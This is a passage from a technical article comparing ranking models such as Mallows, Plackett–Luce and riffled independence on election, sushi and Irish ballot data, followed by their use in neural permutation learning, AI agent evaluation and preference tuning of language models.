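| First | 51.6 | 25.8 | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 28.0 |
| Second | 25.8 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| Third | 12.9 | 21.9 | 30.3 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Fourth | 6.5 | 12.3 | 21.9 | 33.5 | 25.8 | 18.3 |
| Fifth | 3.2 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 51.6 | 23.1 |

Each Mallows column has one peak, and changing φ doesn't add a second. The alternative in place k of the central order comes first with probability φ^(k−1)/S(5) and last with probability φ^(5−k)/S(5), where S(5) is 1 + φ + φ² + φ³ + φ⁴. The product of the two is φ⁴/S(5)² for every k. It is largest at φ = 1, where it equals 1/25. Under the model, an alternative that gets more than a fifth of the first places must get less than a fifth of the last places. For Kiesler the product in the real votes is 0.065, well above 0.04. Siegle's product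 is also above 0.04, by a smaller margin.

When we fit a Mallows model to these ballots, the central order is Bevan, Kiesler, Wright, Siegle, Iscoe, and φ is 0.93. Every entry in its position table lies between 17% and 23%. The camps have opposing preferences, and the model treats their disagreement as noise.

### A fairer comparison on the same ballots

A single Mallows model is a weak baseline for an electorate with two camps. Huang and Guestrin did not fit a mixture of Mallows models to the APA ballots, but the counts that Diaconis and Eriksson print are enough to fit one. The table compares several models fitted to those counts. The number of parameters excludes the choice of central orders and hierarchies, and the last five columns give the expected number of voters ranking Kiesler in each place under each model.

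| Model | Parameters | Divergence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Impartial culture | 0 | 0.150 | 1,148 | 1,148 | 1,148 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| One Mallows model | 1 | 0.139 | 1,227 | 1,191 | 1,151 | 1,107 | 1,062 |
| Kiesler split off | 27 | 0.084 | 1,609 | 960 | 793 | 1,050 | 1,326 |
| Learned hierarchy | 11 | 0.068 | 1,286 | 1,241 | 1,086 | 1,028 | 1,098 |
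| Two Mallows groups | 3 | 0.054 | 1,461 | 1,097 | 979 | 1,021 | 1,180 |
| Iscoe split off | 27 | 0.040 | 1,515 | 1,028 | 901 | 987 | 1,307 |
| Actual votes | – | 0 | 1,609 | 960 | 793 | 1,050 | 1,326 |

The first Mallows group has 39% of voters, φ = 0.55 and the central order Kiesler, Bevan, Iscoe, Wright, Siegle. The second has 61% of voters, φ = 0.78 and the central order Siegle, Wright, Bevan, Iscoe, Kiesler. Together they fit better than the learned hierarchy and use 3 parameters, while the hierarchy uses 11. Other central orders might fit even better.

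A single Plackett–Luce model has four free weights and fits about as well as a single Mallows model, with a divergence of about 0.14. The best chain that splits off one candidate at a time has ten parameters and a divergence of 0.075. Generalised Mallows by alternative is a special case of such a chain, so it can't fit these ballots better.

Overfitting explains little of this. With 5,738 ballots, fitting 27 parameters would lower the divergence by only about 0.002 by chance, so the models would probably rank in the same order on new ballots from the same electorate.

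The table also shows that matching the U-shaped column is a poor guide to overall fit. The model that splits off Kiesler reproduces his column exactly, because it gives his rank its own list of probabilities, but it fits worse overall than the learned hierarchy, which almost flattens the column.

The hierarchy misses the U because it assumes that the order of Bevan and Kiesler is independent of how the two pairs interleave. Of the voters who put both researchers at the top, 65% ranked Kiesler above Bevan, but only 39% did so among those who favoured the clinicians and put both researchers at the bottom.

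Huang and colleagues noticed that the hierarchy underestimates Kiesler's votes. They suggest that members may have voted strategically, by ranking the other side's strongest candidate lower than they actually preferred him. That is possible, but the two Mallows groups produce a similar pattern without any strategy, and the ballots would look much the same if clinicians sincerely liked Kiesler least.

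### Sushi

The sushi survey has no obvious groups, so Huang and Guestrin first divided the ten kinds arbitrarily into two sets of five. They held back 500 rankings and compared three ways of estimating the distribution from the rest:

- a direct, regularised estimate of all 3.6 million probabilities
- a riffle independent model with free interleaving probabilities
- a riffle independent model with a biased shuffle

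The riffle independent models needed far fewer rankings than a direct estimate to predict the held-back ones well, and the biased shuffle was useful when the sample was very small. It also hid some of the disagreement about sea urchin. The experiment is evidence that a short list of probabilities is easier to estimate than a very long one, but because the two sets were arbitrary, it isn't evidence that people think about sushi in these groups. The direct estimate was also easy to beat, since it had to estimate 3.6 million probabilities from a few thousand rankings.

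The hierarchy Huang and Guestrin then learned from all 5,000 rankings is more informative. It splits off sea eel first. Lower down, it groups the three kinds of tuna together, egg with cucumber roll, and sea urchin with salmon roe, a pair that the Mallows mixture fitted to this survey also linked. They describe egg and cucumber roll as the safe choices and sea urchin and salmon roe as the daring ones.

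The top of the hierarchy is less certain than these small groups. In Meek and Meilă's tree for the same survey, sea urchin splits off instead, although the tuna again stay together. Huang and Guestrin checked their tree by resampling the survey 200 times at each of several sample sizes. They tracked parts of the tree separately, such as the tuna group and the position of sea eel, which is sensible because a group can be reliable even when the whole tree is not.

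### Meath

For Meath, Huang and Guestrin tried the natural split, in which the six candidates of the two main parties are riffle independent of the eight others. It reproduced the position table only roughly and did badly for the divisive Sinn Féin candidate and the Christian Solidarity candidate.

The learned hierarchy came much closer. It splits off the Sinn Féin candidate first, which means voters placed that candidate more or less independently of how they ordered the other 13. Further down, the three Fianna Fáil candidates form one group and the three Fine Gael candidates another. An exhaustive search found this tree in 69.7 seconds, and the search with anchors found the same tree in 2.1 seconds.

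In resampled sets of only about 100 ballots, the search still consistently grouped each main party's candidates together. But even the full set of about 2,500 ballots was too small to determine the whole tree. Party groups also appeared on the ballots from Dublin North and Dublin West. The Sinn Féin and Socialist candidates grouped together there too, which could not have happened in Meath because no Socialist stood there.

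Huang and Guestrin also compared the hierarchy with the general insertion model, a chain that removes one candidate at a time. They trained both on 100 samples of each of several sizes and scored them on held-back ballots. The hierarchy did better even with small samples, and it kept improving as the samples grew. Most of its extra parameters describe how voters rank candidates of the two main parties, which a chain models poorly.

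This is a fair test against free insertion probabilities, but it doesn't settle the comparison with generalised Mallows. A chain of 14 candidates has 91 parameters, while the generalised Mallows model nested within it has 13. With few ballots, the smaller model may predict new ballots better, even though it can never fit the observed ones as well.

### Tests against other families

Huang and colleagues explain that their early experiments compared riffled independence with few other models because the method could learn only from complete rankings. This ruled out comparisons with models that also used incomplete ballots. Once they could fit hierarchies to incomplete ballots, they used the whole Meath dataset of more than 60,000 ballots. Over half of the voters in it ranked only three or four candidates.

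The hierarchy was compared with Lebanon and Mao's estimator, the mixture with one group per observed ballot. When both were trained on 5,000 ballots, the hierarchy predicted the remaining ones as well as the estimator or better. When both were trained on 25,000, the estimator was slightly better on average. This is expected, because with enough votes a model with a separate peak for every ballot can approach any distribution. A hierarchy can get only as close as its independence assumptions allow, though it has the advantage that a person can read it.

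Both methods predicted better when they used unfinished ballots. Unfinished ballots also help to find the groups when data are scarce. In one sample of 300 APA ballots, about 100 were complete, and those alone led to the wrong hierarchy. Using all 300 gave the hierarchy that thousands of complete ballots support. The unfinished ballots made little difference with the full APA dataset, because it already has plenty of complete ones.

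Meek and Meilă took the published Huang–Guestrin trees, gave each branching point a single φ, and compared them with trees found by their own search. With training sets of only 90 Meath ballots and 300 sushi rankings, their own trees predicted the held-back rankings better. This tests the shapes of the trees, but not riffled independence with free interleaving probabilities. The training sets were too small to estimate those probabilities, since interleaving two groups of seven candidates takes 3,431 parameters in a general hierarchy, compared with one in theirs.

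A single φ fits poorly when an electorate has two camps. It cannot give both extreme interleavings of the APA's researchers and clinicians more than a sixth of the ballots each, for the same reason that no column of a Mallows position table can be high at both ends. The actual shares are 27.6% and 21.7%. Free interleavings are therefore the better choice for large samples and rival camps, while Meek and Meilă's model suits small samples and voters who broadly agree about which group is better.

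The evidence from the sushi and Meath datasets on how riffled independence compares with Plackett–Luce is indirect. Seshadri and colleagues scored Plackett–Luce, Mallows and their contextual model on both datasets, and Lu and Boutilier scored Mallows mixtures on sushi, but neither comparison included a riffle independent hierarchy. Huang and Guestrin used different training samples and a different selection of ballots, so their scores can't be compared with the others.

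### Grouping the voters instead

A hierarchy puts alternatives into groups and describes all voters with the same set of probabilities. Choulakian and Allard (2020), in *Uncovering and displaying the coherent groups of rank data by exploratory riffle shuffling*, also put the voters into groups. Their method gives each kind of sushi 9 points for first place, 8 for second and so on down to 0, then subtracts the average of 4.5. It then looks for the set of respondents and the set of sushi that together give the largest total score, which yields a group of people and the sushi they tend to favour.

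Within such a group, the method forms clusters of people who give the favoured block the same total score. Each person's ranking then looks like a riffle of two blocks, with one mostly above the other. The method removes the people it has grouped and repeats the process on the rest, until only people who fit no pattern remain. On the sushi survey, the first group contains 2,418 respondents, or 48% of the total, and 12% end up as outliers.

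Choulakian and Allard point out that an earlier mixture analysis identified no outliers, and that its leading group ranked the sushi in almost the same order but contained only 28% of respondents. Their larger group isn't necessarily the better description. Their method explores data without giving each ranking a probability, so there is no likelihood to compare on held-back votes.

They also criticise Huang and Guestrin for choosing the sushi groups ad hoc and the APA groups from background information. The sushi criticism applies to the arbitrary halves but not to the learned hierarchy. The APA criticism seems mistaken, since Huang and Guestrin found those groups by scoring possible splits against the ballots and used the candidates' backgrounds only to interpret the groups.

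The APA ballots still support grouping voters. Two groups of voters account for the two pairs of candidates and for the clinicians' supporters preferring Bevan to Kiesler. A hierarchy finds the pairs but cannot represent that preference. Meek and Meilă mention mixtures of their tree models, which would group both voters and candidates, as a natural next step.

The networks Pérez proposes offer another remedy. Suppose the model inserts Bevan and Kiesler first and the clinicians afterwards. A link could then let the clinicians' places depend on whether Kiesler is above Bevan, which would add a few parameters. Pérez did not test such links on real votes, so it is still unknown whether they improve predictions.

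## How does machine learning use these ranking models?

A neural network can learn how the parts of a ranking depend on one another, so researchers don't have to specify those dependencies in advance. It can also use information about the voters or the alternatives, such as a respondent's age or the pixels of an image. Machine learning researchers build the classical ranking models into such networks, generate test data from these models, and use them to interpret people's judgements of AI systems.

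### Codes that always give a valid ranking

A network that fills all the ranks at once may put the same alternative in two of them. If it filled five ranks independently and at random from five alternatives, only 120 of the 3,125 possible results would be rankings. Severo and colleagues show that such a model can rule out invalid results only by always producing the same ranking.

They therefore train the network to produce a code for the ranking. The Lehmer code uses the same counts as generalised Mallows by rank, which are the numbers of remaining alternatives that the voter skips at each rank, but takes them from a fixed reference order. Number five alternatives 1 to 5 in that order and take the ranking 3 5 4 1 2:

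| Rank | Remaining alternatives | Number skipped | Choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | 1 2 3 4 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 1 2 4 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Third | 1 2 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 1 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The code is 2 3 2 0 0. The first entry can range from 0 to 4, the second from 0 to 3, and so on, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 codes, one for each ranking. A network can therefore draw each entry independently and still get a valid ranking.

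The simplest version draws all the entries in one pass through the network. The entries add up to the swap distance from the reference order, which is 7 in the example. This version is therefore the Mallows model if the probability of each entry is proportional to φ raised to the entry's value. If each entry has its own φ, the result is generalised Mallows by rank.

This works only if the central order is the reference order. Suppose the reference order is A B C, the central order is B A C and φ is 0.5. The other two items follow in reference order with probability 2/3 if A or B comes first, but 1/3 if C does. The second entry then depends on the first, which a one-pass model can't represent.

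Another code records how many alternatives are above each one when it is added by repeated insertion. If the alternatives are inserted in the order 1 to 5, the ranking 3 5 4 1 2 has the code 0 1 0 1 1. A network that draws these entries independently is the general insertion model of Doignon, Pekeč and Regenwetter.

The network can represent dependence between entries by drawing some of them, taking those as input, and drawing more in the next pass. With one pass per entry, it can represent any distribution over rankings. The user can choose the number of passes after training, and using fewer is faster but less accurate.

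### Puzzles, cycles and films

The usual test for such networks is a jigsaw puzzle, in which the network must restore the order of an image's shuffled squares. Severo and colleagues' networks clearly outperformed earlier methods on colour photographs, and needed only one pass to do so. But the researchers point out that each puzzle has only one solution, so these puzzles can't test whether a network has learned a distribution over many rankings.

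The usual score can also mislead when pieces are identical. Min and Gomes (2026), in *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching*, cut images of handwritten digits into 16 squares, many of them blank. Half of these puzzles have at least 5,040 correct solutions, but the usual score counts only one as correct. Their network scored 3.2%, although it restored 92.5% of the images perfectly.

An earlier method for these puzzles, Symmetric Diffusers (Zhang, Yang and Liao, 2024), riffle-shuffles the pieces repeatedly until their order is random, and trains a network to reverse the shuffles step by step. Severo and colleagues describe each reverse step as using a generalised Plackett–Luce model. The riffles serve only to destroy the order, so the method doesn't assume riffled independence. With slight pixel noise added to make every piece unique, it placed 58.5% of pieces correctly in 16-piece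 puzzles and 18.5% in 36-piece puzzles. Min and Gomes's network placed 63.5% and 41.1%.

Severo and colleagues used cyclic permutations as a test with many correct answers. Suppose ten people each give one present and receive one. The arrangement is cyclic if following the presents from giver to receiver passes through all ten people before returning to the start. One in ten arrangements is cyclic, or 362,880 in all. The networks trained on a fifth of these, and about four fifths of the arrangements they then produced were new, so they had not simply memorised the examples.

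With one pass, a network that filled the places directly often produced invalid results. The Lehmer and insertion codes always produced valid results, and produced cycles more often than chance. A third code, which records the swaps in a shuffle, produced only cycles, because an arrangement is cyclic exactly when the shuffle never leaves an item in place before the last step. This result favors the third code, but nobody expects voters' rankings to follow such a rule. With ten passes, every version learned the distribution.

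The film experiment, which is closer to real preferences, used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Severo and colleagues had networks place up to 50 films in a user's ranking, given that user's ordering of the first few. Insertion codes suit this task because the known films can go in first. The networks beat both baselines, and placing all the remaining films in one pass worked about as well as placing them one at a time.

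But those baselines were weak. One ranked films by how many people had watched them, and the other inserted the remaining films at random. A mixture of Mallows or Plackett–Luce models fitted to the ratings would have been a more informative comparison.

### A test with known probabilities

Researchers can test a network more strictly on a distribution they define themselves, because they can compare the network's output with the true probabilities. Min and Gomes used Mallows mixtures for this.

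The network starts with an m by m table in which each alternative has an equal share of every rank, and adds random noise. It then changes the table in small steps until a standard matching algorithm can convert it to the nearest ranking. The method subtracts the row and column averages from each step, so every row and column still adds up to 1. Different noise can lead to different rankings for the same input.

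In each test case, eight random input numbers determined the central orders and shares of two or three Mallows groups with φ = 0.37. In training, the network received these numbers and one ranking drawn from the mixture, but not the central orders. Min and Gomes then drew 1,000 rankings from each model for each of 200 new inputs.

The second column of the table gives the total variation distance from the true distribution, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two distributions have no ranking in common. The other columns give the error in the groups' shares, after assigning each ranking to the nearest central order:

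| Model | Distance, 6 alternatives, 2 opposite groups | Share error, same case | Share error, 8 alternatives, 2 opposite groups | Share error, 8 alternatives, 3 random groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True distribution | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| One Plackett–Luce model | 0.439 | 0.066 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Gumbel–Sinkhorn | 0.491 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.136 |
| Flow network | 0.328 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.106 |
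| Flow network, item-level input | 0.295 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Four Plackett–Luce groups | 0.245 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

Even the true distribution scores 0.196, because 1,000 draws can't exactly reproduce the probabilities of 720 rankings. Gumbel–Sinkhorn is a neural method that scores every pairing of an alternative with a rank, adds noise, and picks the best assignment.

A single Plackett–Luce model has only one peak, so it fails when voters form opposed groups, as it did with the two camps earlier. With ten alternatives, about half of the model's rankings were further from both camps' central orders than 95% of the real rankings were.

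The flow network does much better with opposite groups, but the mixture of four Plackett–Luce models is best throughout. The test favours the mixture, since the data also came from a few groups with one peak each. The mixture is also only partly classical, because a neural network of similar size calculates its weights from the input and the classical formula only turns those weights into rankings.

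Nobody knows the true distribution for the sushi survey, so the survey gives the mixture no such advantage. Min and Gomes trained the models on 4,000 respondents and generated rankings for the other 1,000 from details such as age, gender and region. They then compared the generated distribution of favourite sushi with the real one. The error was 0.169 for a single Plackett–Luce model, 0.070 for the mixture, and 0.060 or 0.051 for the two flow networks. The rankings of the 4,000 training respondents differ from those of the other 1,000 by 0.035, so the flow networks come fairly close to the limit set by sampling. For the top three in order, the mixture was slightly better than either flow network.

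The flow network needs several steps to get these results. Its error for the favourite sushi was 0.395 with one step and 0.061 with five. The one-step error is high because the starting noise carries no information about which ranking to aim for, so the first step moves towards an average.

### Ranking AI agents on many tasks

Comparing AI agents is similar to voting, with each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly different methods find the right ranking when every test costs money. In each round, a method chooses a task and two agents, observes the agents' scores on that task, and updates its ranking.

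The first experiments used artificial evaluations because real ones have no known correct ranking. A true order of eight agents was drawn, then 50 task rankings were drawn from a Mallows model centred on that order, with φ = 0.3 or 0.6. For each task, eight average scores between 0 and 100 were drawn and assigned to the agents in the order of the task's ranking. Each observation was an agent's average score plus noise. Drawing the task rankings from a Plackett–Luce model instead gave consistent results.

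The table shows the average error over 10,000 rounds in identifying and ordering the top three agents, where 0 is perfect:

| Method | Artificial, φ = 0.3 | Artificial, φ = 0.6 | Atari games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo ratings | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. Soft Condorcet Optimization searches for ratings whose order has a small total swap distance to the results, using a smooth approximation of that distance.

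Averaging the scores is among the best methods on artificial data but the worst of the sixteen tested on real results from 57 Atari games. The Mallows model probably doesn't cause this difference, since the rankings vary between games by an amount within the range the experiment covered. In 15 of the games (26%), the agents' ranking is at least eight swaps from the overall order. With eight alternatives, a Mallows model puts 1% of rankings that far away at φ = 0.3 and 39% at φ = 0.6.

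The way the experiment generated scores is a more likely cause. Eight random numbers between 0 and 100 are evenly spaced on average, so the best agent on a task scores 89 points on average, the next 78, and so on. Averaging such scores is almost the same as using Borda's rule, which works well on Mallows votes. Real game scores can be very unevenly spaced. Lanctot and colleagues rescaled every game to run from 0 to 100, but one exceptional agent can still leave all the others close together near the bottom.

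The Atari comparison also favours Soft Condorcet Optimization. The true ranking was unknown, so Lanctot and colleagues used the Kemeny ranking of the 57 games as the correct answer, and Soft Condorcet Optimization minimises a smooth version of the distance that defines that ranking.

### Learning from people's choices between responses

Ranking models also help to tune language models. Typically, a person or another AI system chooses the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers commonly model these choices with Bradley–Terry, using a reward for each response as its utility. One approach fits a separate model of the rewards and then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model by defining the reward as β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after tuning to its probability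 before. Suppose β = 0.1 and tuning has made the chosen response ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The rewards then differ by 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46, and Bradley–Terry gives the observed choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.46), or 61%.

Judges often rank more than two responses, but developers split the rankings into pairs or keep only the best and worst. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, instead fit a model directly to a judge's top few choices. They try Plackett–Luce and a Mallows-type model that they had introduced earlier for shopping choices, which is based on the reverse major index.

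With the reverse major index, the penalty for a judge's first choice is proportional to the number of responses that the language model places above it. If the judge ranks the top two of five responses, placing the second choice above the first adds 4 to the count, and placing any other response above the second choice adds 1. Prompts on which the model is more certain get more weight.

A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Tang and Feng therefore replace each jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, which changes which pairs affect training most. If the rejected response has a reward 5 higher than the chosen one, the pair's gradient is about twice as large as a tied pair's under Bradley–Terry, but only about 1/38 as large under the smoothed index. This limits the damage from a mistaken judgement, but it also makes the model slower to correct its own serious errors.

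They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A reward model, not people, ranked the responses used for training. The first two columns give the percentage of wins against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and the third gives wins against an older GPT-4 on harder technical prompts, Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
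|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs from the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SimPO, another pairwise method | 38.8 | 44.2 | 33.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Reverse major index, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Reverse major index, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The reverse major index raises the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.8 points over DPO, and 8.5 of those points come from changing the ranking model while still using pairs. Longer rankings add less, and asking for a top three or four instead of a top two brings no clear benefit.

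Most of the AlpacaEval gain disappears after adjusting for length, which suggests that the tuned model wins partly by writing longer answers. On another model, Gemma-2-9B, the new method beats DPO by 3.7 points on the raw score but loses by 2.4 after the adjustment. On Mistral-7B it still wins clearly after the adjustment, but SimPO does better on Arena-Hard. The results are a good reason to try alternatives to Bradley–Terry, but they don't show that the reverse major index describes human judgement better, because the training responses weren't ranked by people.

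### Summarising a judge's rankings

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used ranking models to compare five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B after training. Four were trained on judgements from different groups of people, including a panel of 145 chosen by lottery to resemble the US adult population. The AI model GPT-5.2 ranked the five versions' answers to each of 3,000 questions five times, by how well they followed principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

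| Source of training judgements | Average place | Plackett–Luce utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Panel chosen by lottery | 2.54 | 0.375 |
| Existing US sample | 2.88 | 0.113 |
| All raters, weighted by chance of selection | 2.99 | 0.071 |
| All raters, unweighted | 3.07 | 0.026 |
| No tuning | 3.51 | −0.584 |

Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Mallows all put the five versions in this order, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method. But all six summarise judgements by the same AI system, so their agreement doesn't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

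The φ of 0.219 printed for the fitted Mallows model must be an exponent. Used directly as the φ defined here, it would give the winner an average place of 1.28. Converting it gives φ = 0.80 and an average place of 2.57, close to the observed one. At that φ, each version should beat the next 55% of the time, but the lottery panel's version beats the US sample's 57.6% of the time, and weighting the raters beats not weighting them only 52.0% of the time. The utilities show these unequal gaps, which a single φ cannot represent.

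### Where the older models are still in use

Neural models now handle most ranking tasks where the right order depends on detailed input and training data are plentiful, as with images. These networks often still use the older formulas, as in the Plackett–Luce mixture that performed so well for Min and Gomes.

The flow network has about 840,000 parameters, and with 4,000 sushi rankings it only matched that mixture. None of these studies tested small elections with a few hundred ballots and no information about the voters, where a Mallows model needs only a central order and one φ. A flow network also has no simple formula for the probability of a particular ranking, so it is hard to score by its likelihood on new ballots. Severo and colleagues' networks can calculate that probability when they draw one entry at a time, but they must process all the alternatives together, so their memory use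 grows with the square of the number of alternatives. A model that scores each alternative separately, as Plackett–Luce does, can handle much longer lists.

The older models also remain useful for evaluating AI systems. Plackett–Luce utilities are easy to read and compare, and experimenters can use a Mallows model to test methods against a correct order, which real scores don't provide.
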